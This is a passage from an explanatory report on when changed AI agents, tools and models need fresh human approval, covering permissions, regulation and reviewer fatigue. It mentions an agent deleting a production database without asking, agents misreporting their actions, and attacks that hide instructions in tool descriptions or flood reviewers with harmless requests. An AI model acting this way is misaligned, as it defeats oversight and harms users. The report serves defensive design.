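This remedy works best against the Replit deletion, because an agent without access to the production database can't delete it, whatever it has been told or has forgotten. Masad's separation of the databases works on the same principle. The hard part is translating the plan into permissions, since a plan such as "Add wind speed to the forecast" doesn't specify which files the agent will need. Narrow limits would stop the agent constantly, while broad ones would allow most of the departures they were meant to prevent. If a model does the translation, the user needs to see the resulting permissions as well as the plan. The limits also don't prevent bad edits to files the agent is allowed to change.

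*Fixed sequences of tool calls* are stricter still. Liu and colleagues mention ReWOO, a system from 2023 that plans all its actions in advance. If the user approves the full list of calls and software runs only those, the agent cannot depart from the plan. The deletion would not have run, because it wasn't on any list Lemkin had approved. A fixed sequence suits a routine job such as producing the same report every month, although the approved calls can still go wrong if conditions change before they run. It doesn't suit most programming, because the agent has to read the code before it can plan its edits.

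### Pausing for a revised plan

All of these limits will sometimes stop an agent that has found a real problem with its plan, and the agent then needs a way to propose a new one. Some users have set this up themselves. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey tells the agent not to write code until the two have agreed on the scope, and requires approval before it expands the task.

An instruction like that depends on the agent noticing that it is about to leave the plan. In the Replit case, the agent had been told to ask and didn't. The pause is more reliable when software triggers it, by refusing an action that the permissions don't cover. Suppose Tomas's agent discovers that the database has nowhere to store wind speed. The process could then run as follows:

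1. The agent tries to add a column to the live database, and the application refuses.
2. The agent writes a revised plan with the new step and a reason for it.
3. The application shows Tomas how the revised plan differs from the one he accepted, along with what the agent has done so far.
4. Tomas accepts the revision, rejects it, or allows the new column only in a test database.
5. The application records his decision, changes the agent's permissions to match and makes the accepted plan the new baseline.

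The comparison in step 3 has to start from the plan Tomas accepted. If the agent has revised its plan several times, each version may differ only slightly from the one before, even though the total change is large. The list of completed work should come from the application's own log, because agents' reports aren't reliable enough. Mittal and colleagues found 679 complaints about agents that misreported their own actions, almost as many as they found about execution deviation.

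Mittal and colleagues recommend something similar for the interface. It would group the work by goal, instead of showing every action in chronological order, and prompt the user to step in when the terms of the task change. They haven't tested this design, so it isn't known whether people would catch more deviations with it.

A pause at the wrong moment can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new, and Tomas may not answer until the next morning. For work like that, the plan should list the points where the agent can safely stop, and the application should check the permissions for a whole stage before the agent begins it.

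## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Tomas's agent paused because the new database column was outside the permissions set before the work began. Most changes don't have such a clear limit, so somebody has to decide which ones are material. A team can ask for a new approval after every change, ask only when the meaning or effect changes, or approve a range of changes in advance and ask only about the rest.

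### Ask after any change

Under this rule, software compares fingerprints, and a person reviews everything that differs. Nobody has to define in advance which changes are material, and an attacker cannot avoid review by making a harmful edit look minor. Cursor adopted this rule for its server entries.

The rule works badly when changes are common. If a team gets forty alerts a week and thirty-nine concern spelling or icons, reviewers will probably start approving without reading, and the log will record approvals of changes nobody reviewed. The rule also delays repairs, because the old version stays in use, or the tool stays blocked, until someone responds. It also misses changes outside the fingerprint, such as a new handler.

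### Ask only when the meaning or effect changes

Reviewers get fewer, more relevant requests under this rule. Dana approved the weather tool for what it does, so reordering its list of inputs gives her no reason to reconsider.

The changes have to be sorted first. A program can do this when the question is narrow, as `range-diff` does for rebased commits and formation-consistent dispatch does for pending tool calls. Broader questions have to go to a language model, the publisher or a person who screens changes for everyone else.

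When the sorter wrongly treats a change as minor, the reviewer never sees the change and can't catch the mistake. Even the weather company's edit from "city" to "town" could matter, since a model might conclude that the tool doesn't cover London. A language model that sorts changes also has to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead it. A publisher that sorts its own changes has an incentive to call them minor, because doing so avoids a review.

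The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on manufacturers to make this first judgment for many medical devices. A manufacturer needs a new clearance, known as a 510(k), if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) acknowledges that manufacturers and the agency sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. A manufacturer that decides it doesn't need a new clearance has to document the change, so an inspector can examine the reasoning later.

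### Approve a range of changes in advance

A person can also set limits and tests once and let software or the supplier check each change against them. Dana might accept any rewording of the weather tool's description that adds no inputs, mentions no other tools and doesn't change the server's address. She would hear only about changes that break one of those conditions.

This lets her consider the risks once, with time to think, and it lets useful repairs take effect immediately. But the limits may be too wide, or the tests may fail to cover the problem, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy. An attacker who knows the limits can also stay just inside them. Limits also go out of date, as Dana's would if her employer began using the weather tool to schedule deliveries.

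A team can set different rules for different kinds of changes. For example, it could require a new approval for any change to a tool's permissions but allow a range of edits to its description without one.

### Weighing a review against its cost

Suppose a change has probability *p* of being harmful, a harmful change would cause a loss *L*, and a reviewer would catch it with probability *d*. Accepting the change without review has an expected loss of *pL*. A review that costs *C* reduces the expected loss to *p*(1 − *d*)*L* but adds *C*. Asking again is therefore worthwhile when

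*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

The numbers below are invented:

| | Reworded description | New write permission |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is harmful (*p*) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that the reviewer would catch it (*d*) | 30% | 60% |
| Loss if a harmful change gets through (*L*) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected benefit of a review (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $0.60 | $600 |
| Cost of a review (*C*) | $5 | $20 |
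| Ask again? | No | Yes |

The probability of harm is usually the hardest number to estimate, so it can help to calculate how high it would have to be for a review to be worthwhile. That threshold is *C* ÷ (*d* × *L*). For the write permission, it is about 0.07%, or one change in 1,500. Few teams could be confident that new write permissions are harmful less often than that, so most can decide to review them without a precise estimate. For the reworded description, the threshold is about 0.8%. If a program detects that the new wording includes an instruction to call a different tool, the probability of harm could easily be higher than that, which would make a review worthwhile.

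The FDA takes a simpler approach to the same problem. Software failures tend to be systematic, so the agency considers traditional statistics unsuitable for estimating how often they will occur. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone.

The formula only compares reviewing a change with accepting it, so it can lead to a bad decision when reviewers are unlikely to find the problem. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of catching a harmful write permission, the expected benefit of review would fall to $10, less than the review costs. But accepting the permission would still have an expected loss of $1,000. The team should then consider keeping the old version, narrowing the permission or finding someone better able to judge it.

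The inputs also depend on the review policy. If a team never reviews descriptions, attackers have a reason to put their instructions there, and an estimate based on ordinary maintenance will be too low. If the team reviews everything, reviewers will tire and catch less. The estimated burden of a review should include the work it delays as well as the reviewer's time.

### Small changes that add up

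Each change in a series can pass a test that the combined changes would fail. Suppose Dana's employer approves a model that scores 95% on its email tests, and automatically accepts any update that lowers the score by no more than one percentage point. These scores are also invented, and the test set is large enough to measure them accurately.

| Version | Score | Change from previous version | Change from approved baseline |
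|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 95.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 94.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Update 2 | 93.4% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Update 3 | 92.6% | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Update 4 | 91.8% | −0.8 | −3.2 |

If the software compares each update with the version before it, all four updates pass, and the employer ends up with a model that makes 64% more errors than the one it approved. The software would stop at the second update if it used the approved baseline for comparison instead.

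Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One update might let a tool read local files, and a later one might let it send text to a web address. A reviewer who sees only the second change might reasonably accept it without realizing that the tool can now send local files to outsiders.

A medical device manufacturer may make several changes without a new 510(k) submission. The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare the device each time with the one in its most recent clearance, and requires a new submission once the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold. When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together.

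Comparing an update with the previous version is still useful, because it shows which update caused a problem and whether users have lost an earlier improvement. If a model's score rises from 95% to 98% and then falls to 95.5%, the score is still above the baseline, but users have lost 2.5 percentage points that they may have come to rely on.

Re-approval can also allow drift. If a manager accepts update 2 because it is only slightly worse, 93.4% becomes the new baseline and the decline can continue from there. Showing the first approved version beside each new request would make the total decline visible.

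### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The FDA has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A law enacted in December 2022 lets it authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

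- A description of the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They must keep the device within its intended use.
- A protocol for making and testing them. This covers the data, retraining, pass marks and how the manufacturer will tell users. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out.
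- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

The manufacturer should compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. The FDA suggests defining clear limits on any automatic updates the plan allows.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original device's. If a retrained model meets that standard, the manufacturer can release it, update the labeling and tell users, without a new application.

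In a second scenario, retraining leaves the alarm's accuracy unchanged, but the manufacturer discovers that the model can now also predict instability before it begins. Although the device has apparently improved, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability because the plan included no methods for testing predictions. The FDA had agreed to a particular kind of improvement and a way to verify it, so other improvements still need their own review.

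Widening the limits generally requires a new application as well. Otherwise a manufacturer could evade them by rewriting the plan whenever a change didn't fit. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make it illegal to sell the device, so the limits have more force than a setting that a developer can turn off.

The guidance isn't binding, and its examples don't show how often real plans let a harmful update through. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), as final in August 2025, with the same three parts. Regulators elsewhere are also considering the idea. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which gives principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according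 to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

A plan like this assumes that the manufacturer knows when its model changes, which is less certain when a device runs on another company's language model. On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that existing rules require new testing after a design change, while a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct modification. The paper's suggestions include periodic benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output.

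The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to an outside model. Its options for handling changes range from internal documentation to authorization before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 responses with widely varying advice.

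### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines approval in advance with a test of effects for *high-risk* AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical care. These systems need a new conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. Sysart's *Substantial Modification AI System Changes EU AI Act* paraphrases the definition of this term as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

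A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes at the start, much as a device manufacturer can. The provider has to judge whether any change outside the plan affects compliance. That can be difficult even for something as small as a new system prompt, which could change how a hiring tool explains rejections without affecting its accuracy.

Providers don't yet have much official help with this judgment. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that these cover only which systems count as high-risk. In June the Commission's AI Office was still developing the guidelines on modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI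 Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The high-risk rules don't apply yet because EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028.

### Modified general-purpose models in the EU

The EU uses a different test for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The test determines whether a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the test in July, shortly before those duties began to apply on August 2.

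Whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For example, if training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model with 10²² operations uses about 0.3% of the original total, which is far below the threshold.

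A modifier often doesn't know how much computing power the original model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that can't estimate this should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even a modifier above the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

Computing power is easier to measure than meaning, so companies are less likely to disagree about the result. But it measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect, and a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold will exempt most fine-tuning. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid burdening thousands of small developers, but the threshold would be a poor rule for deciding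 whether to test a modified model again.

The threshold also doesn't apply to the original provider. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines treat the provider's own later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power they use. A customer could receive a heavily retrained model that still counts as the same model under EU law. The legal test assigns duties to companies, so a customer needs a separate test for deciding when a change requires a new approval of its own.

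### Substantially modified models in California

California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Since January 1, 2026, they have had to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The same rule covers "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

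Developers must disclose a substantial modification, but no official has to approve the modified model. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a modification is substantial. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they make that judgment. This lets outsiders criticize a company's test, but each company can set its own. A developer that expects an update's effect to be subtle, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, might sincerely conclude that it doesn't have to publish a new report.

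The state could make the law's terms more precise, but not quickly. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write rules on the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final law instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. The department must start reviewing definitions such as "frontier model" by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

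### Re-evaluation triggers in safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and controlling severe risks from its models. SB 53 now requires large developers to have one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, reviewing safeguards when the   company decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before customers have access to it.

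Release decisions are a natural time to test a model, but it can also change a great deal between them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy therefore also called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last model to have had one, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are examples of possible triggers, not current commitments.

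Anthropic's trigger measured growth from the last assessed model rather than the latest one, so ten small improvements would count together, as they should. The time limit also helped cover changes that use little computation, such as better prompts or access to new tools.

Triggers based on computation are less useful for detecting changes in behavior. The GPT-4o update involved no known leap in capability, so such a trigger might not have required new tests. Even if it had, tests for dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't have measured sycophancy. A developer also needs triggers for changes to the system prompt, the training signal or the tools a model can use, with tests chosen for what each change could affect.

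### A security patch that must ship today

Requiring a new approval after every change is risky when the version in use has a known flaw, because the flaw remains while the team waits. Suppose a patch has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a harmful patch would cause a $100,000 loss, and a reviewer would catch half of harmful patches. Reviewing the patch before installing it then prevents an expected loss of $250. If waiting until tomorrow for that review leaves a 1% chance of an attack that would also cause a $100,000 loss, the expected loss from the delay is $1,000. On these invented numbers, the team should install the patch now and review it afterward.

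Similarly, the FDA is unlikely to require a new 510(k) for a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, provided the manufacturer confirms that the change doesn't affect anything else. If the manufacturer finds another effect, the FDA expects it to assess the change like any other.

An emergency patch's exemption from prior review has to depend on what the patch does, because anyone can label a change urgent. The attacker in the tj-actions case disguised a malicious commit as a routine dependency update. A team could agree in advance to exempt an emergency patch that comes through a verified account, changes only the affected component, passes the usual tests and can be undone. The team would also set a deadline for reviewing it afterwards. A patch that needs new permissions would fall outside those limits and require a person's decision that day.

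### A model that is better on average but worse for one group

Suppose a program detects 90% of harmful skin lesions in each of two patient groups. After an update, it detects 94% in the larger group, which has nine-tenths of the patients, but only 80% in the smaller one. The average detection rate rises from 90% to 92.6%, but the share of lesions missed in the smaller group doubles from 10% to 20%.

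If every change needs approval, a reviewer will see the update, but one who sees only the average will probably approve it. A rule based on a change's effects works if it counts improvements as well as losses. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) treats a significant effect in either direction as a possible reason for a new clearance, so a higher average wouldn't exempt the update.

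When a plan for changes is approved in advance, the result depends on whether the plan sets a separate minimum for each group. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider which high-risk groups to evaluate and how they will notice changes in performance for particular groups. If the plan said that no group's detection rate could fall by more than two points, the manufacturer couldn't release this update under it.

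Small groups are harder to test. If the manufacturer tested each version on a separate set of 100 harmful lesions from the smaller group, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two results by about five points. The ten-point drop would probably be noticeable, but a real drop of five points could easily go undetected. The manufacturer would need more cases from that group than a representative sample would include, and it could still miss a drop in a group that nobody had thought to measure.

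Choosing between the two versions is also partly a question of fairness, which a statistical test can't settle. If the developer wants to accept a loss for one group in exchange for a gain for another, someone responsible for both groups should make that decision explicitly.

### A tool whose owner has changed

Suppose the weather company sells its service and the new owner doesn't change the tool's definition. The definition still matches its fingerprint, has the same meaning, and falls within any range that Dana approved. If the three rules are applied only to the definition, none of them will detect the sale.

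The approval record can include the operator's identity, such as the web domain, the publishing account or the signing key. Software can then ask for approval again when one of these changes, as Kraishan proposes for a tool that moves to a new host. But if a buyer acquired the whole company, with its domain, accounts and keys, nothing in the technical record would change. Dana's employer would learn of the sale only from the news, or from the seller if a contract required it to give notice.

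Medical device regulators handle such sales through registration. A draft FDA guidance would have the new owner of a 510(k) clearance promptly update the device's listings, so that safety alerts and recalls rely on accurate information, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. Relying on registration is easier to justify for a medical device than for a remote tool, because the device's new owner still has to follow FDA rules when it changes the product, while the new owner of a weather tool can usually replace the handler the same day without telling anyone.

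Whether a new approval is needed therefore depends on what the new owner can do. If Dana's employer runs a pinned copy of the tool on its own machines that sends nothing to the owner, the sale changes nothing until the next update. If the tool is remote and receives her location, her original approval relied on trust in a company that no longer controls it, and she should have the chance to decide again before the assistant sends anything more.

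## Running re-approvals without exhausting reviewers

Dana can reconsider one weather tool in a few minutes. But if her employer has approved 200 MCP servers, someone has to answer a steady stream of re-approval requests, and how well they answer depends partly on how many requests they get.

### How many changes to expect

Bharti's study of the official MCP registry gives a rough idea of the workload. Bharti reconstructed 120 observations of the registry over 88.6 days, while it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. A median of 1.47% of servers changed per day, counting a change to any part of a server's registry entry.

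It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding. If every server had the same independent chance of changing each day, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%

When Bharti followed the same servers for 30 days, only 11.9% had changed. The formula assumes that changes are spread evenly across servers, but three-quarters of them never changed during the study, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes.

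At the study's rates, an employer with 200 approved servers would get about 88 alerts a month if a change to any registry field triggered one. Only about 24 servers would produce those alerts, so pinning or replacing the few that change most often could remove much of the work. If only description changes triggered alerts, the rate would be 2.04 per 1,000 servers per day, or about twelve a month for the 200 servers. An employer that mostly uses established servers might get fewer alerts, because new servers change more often. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate of changes to any field fell from 20.2 per 1,000 servers per day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

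These descriptions are registry blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the tool definitions that models read, which could change more or less often.

### Why past changes are a poor guide

Although a few servers account for most of the changes, rechecking only those that changed most in the past can miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their earlier description changes and selected the top 5%. This group included only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed later.

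Past changes had some predictive value. Among servers present in both halves of the study, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But only about 5% of servers had any earlier description change, so ranking servers by past changes couldn't distinguish among the others. The ranking also couldn't include servers that arrived later, which accounted for roughly half of all description changes.

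Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its fingerprint changes, and rechecking the whole catalogue periodically. For about 19,000 servers, a full recheck takes about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or about 630 a day if done monthly. Bharti runs a commercial scanner of MCP servers, but the recommendation is based on registry data that Bharti has released publicly.

Software can check 200 servers every night and contact a person only about mismatches. If people reread all 200 every month instead, they would do about seven reviews a day, more than twice the number of alerts. The nightly check also catches changes whose alerts failed.

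The text under review has to be current too. Of the 747 outdated verdicts from Bharti's scanner, 379 were already outdated when it issued them, because its copy of the registry was old. The scanner no longer issues verdicts on copies more than 24 hours old.

### How repetition weakens attention

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. In a 2014 experiment reported in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same dialog box repeatedly and then changed the text in one field. With more repetition, the share who responded to the change fell to a third. Two designs resisted this effect, and both made people interact with the field that had changed.

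In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to install apps on their own phones for three weeks and to reject any that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same style of warning and 76% among those whose warnings varied in appearance. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

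The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, not many more than the three daily alerts in the 200-server example. Limiting the number of requests therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will answer them carefully. About a third of the students' warnings were risky, though, and reviewers who almost never see a harmful change might lose attention faster.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a tiring reviewer has to check an agent's actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%:

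reliability after *n* requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th request. Sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by surrounding a harmful request with many harmless ones.

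Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so a team can't use the simulation to work out how many requests its reviewers can handle. But the simulation shows that if people tire in roughly this way, asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively.

### What acceptance rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. Someone who refused ten at random would have the same acceptance rate but would probably let every harmful request through.

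OpenAI's experience suggests that most approval requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. The model approved about 99% of these requests in use at OpenAI, yet it refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all requests in practice and still be good at detecting those that go too far.

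To measure how well people catch bad requests, researchers have to include some that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

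The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result while promoting auto mode, its automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits the earlier research on warnings.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 out-of-task actions, or 40.3%. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers might welcome.

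Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group received about 11 requests instead of 18 but blocked only 40% of the out-of-task actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on everything. Fewer requests didn't make people stricter, so a team can't assume that reducing requests will be enough.

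The evidence from longer use is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. They may have stopped looking as closely at the agents' code, or that code may have improved. The study had no measure of code quality that could show which explanation was right.

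*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers in which 47.7% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

People also respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, so some may have moved from approving each step to watching the work, rather than neglecting it.

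Restricting what an agent can access is a safer way to reduce approval requests than allowing everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%, and warns that "always allow" settings silently widen what the user trusts. A sandbox only helps if it is configured correctly.

### What the reviewer should see

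A re-approval request should show what changed since the baseline, in words the reviewer understands, with any new powers first. Suppose the weather company adds an optional input for a home address and changes "city" to "town". Dana might see this:

```text
get_weather has changed since you approved it on Monday.

NEW POWER
The assistant could send your home address to this tool.

NEW WORDING
Before: Get the current weather for a city
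Now:    Get the current weather for a town

UNCHANGED
Server address and required inputs

The tool is blocked until you decide.
```

She could then approve the tool with or without the home address, keep it blocked, or remove it. Asking her specifically about the address follows the design that resisted habituation in the dialog-box experiment. The application should reserve that extra step for new powers, because using it for every spelling correction would annoy people and slow them down.

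Ordinary code should compare the stored text with the current text. A publisher's release notes can help explain a change, but a malicious publisher could use them to hide one. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work by Google DeepMind on attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

Reviewers sometimes need an explanation of a change's effect as well as the raw change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. If the application can't determine a command's effect, it should mark the effect as unknown in the request.

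The request should also show whether the user can undo the effect. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so a clear label could direct attention to the requests that need it. The researchers also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. When a tool changes, the application should record whether Dana rejected this version or no longer wants the tool at all. Otherwise it may ask her again about a tool she has already ruled out.

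Minor changes can wait for a weekly batch, which interrupts people less often. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The higher figure isn't evidence that they are better at finding danger, because users may reject a plan when they want a different design. Changes that give the system new powers should be reviewed separately, because a reviewer could miss them in a batch of minor changes such as spelling corrections.

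### Who decides

The decision should go to someone who understands the change and has authority over what it puts at risk. Dana can decide whether to share her own address, but she probably shouldn't decide alone whether a tool may read her employer's customer records.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output under review. A developer whose release depends on an updated tool, for instance, has a reason to approve it quickly. The same paper suggests rotating reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue, and Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. A reviewer who is new to a tool doesn't know its history, so rotation requires earlier approval records to be easy to find.

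A team also needs a limit on how many reviews one person handles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers if the queue exceeds that limit.

Automated reviewers can do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, so a tired person checking after auto mode would have added little. But these commands were obviously dangerous. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what users wanted, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17%, usually because it misclassified something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

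Neither company tested its reviewer model on changed tool definitions or new model versions. For re-approvals, such a model could sensibly put urgent changes first and block obvious dangers, while a person decides on material changes.

### What runs while a request waits

The reviewer may not answer for hours. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from the opening of an agent's pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work. The team therefore has to choose what runs in the meantime:

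| Choice | Cost | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the artifact | Work that needs it stops | People approve hastily to get back to work | New powers and unexplained changes |
| Keep the approved version | Users wait for improvements | Known flaws stay in use | Local tools, pinned code and model snapshots |
| Allow limited use | Someone has to set and test the limits | The limits miss the harmful part | Changes that affect one separable function |
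| Run the new version and review it later | Little delay | Harm occurs before the review | Urgent patches and minor edits that meet rules set in advance |

Keeping the approved version is often the best choice, but it isn't possible for most remote tools because the operator controls the handler. In those cases, the application can block the tool or limit the data it receives.

If nobody answers by the deadline, the application should send the request to another reviewer and leave the interim restriction in place. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get a change approved by submitting it on a holiday weekend.

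### When approvals expire

An expiry date makes someone reconsider whether they still need a tool, even if it hasn't changed, but it also creates work. If 200 approvals each last 90 days, reviewers will have about 67 renewals a month, more than five times the estimated number of description changes. Yearly expiry would reduce the renewals to about 17 a month.

Short approval periods make sense for powerful permissions and temporary jobs, while low-risk tools can have longer ones. The application can suspend tools that nobody has used for a few months and request re-approval only if someone needs them again. This removes unnecessary access without creating a request for every unused tool. Staggering the remaining expiry dates prevents approvals from all expiring on the same morning.

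### How to roll back

A team can return to an approved version only if it has kept a working copy, including the settings and libraries that version needs. It should practice the rollback before an emergency and measure how long it takes. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

A rollback could proceed as follows:

1. Stop new calls to the changed artifact and hold any that are waiting.
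2. Confirm that the old version is still safe to use, since someone may have found a flaw in it after the approval.
3. Restore it and check its fingerprint against the approval record.
4. Discard the waiting calls or form them again, because the same call can have a different effect under an older version.
5. Use the logs to find what the changed version did, then repair the damage.

The last step often takes longest. Restoring an old email tool doesn't retrieve messages the new one sent. If the new version had access to passwords or keys, the team has to replace them. If a remote tool has no old version available, the team can only cut off access and switch to another service.

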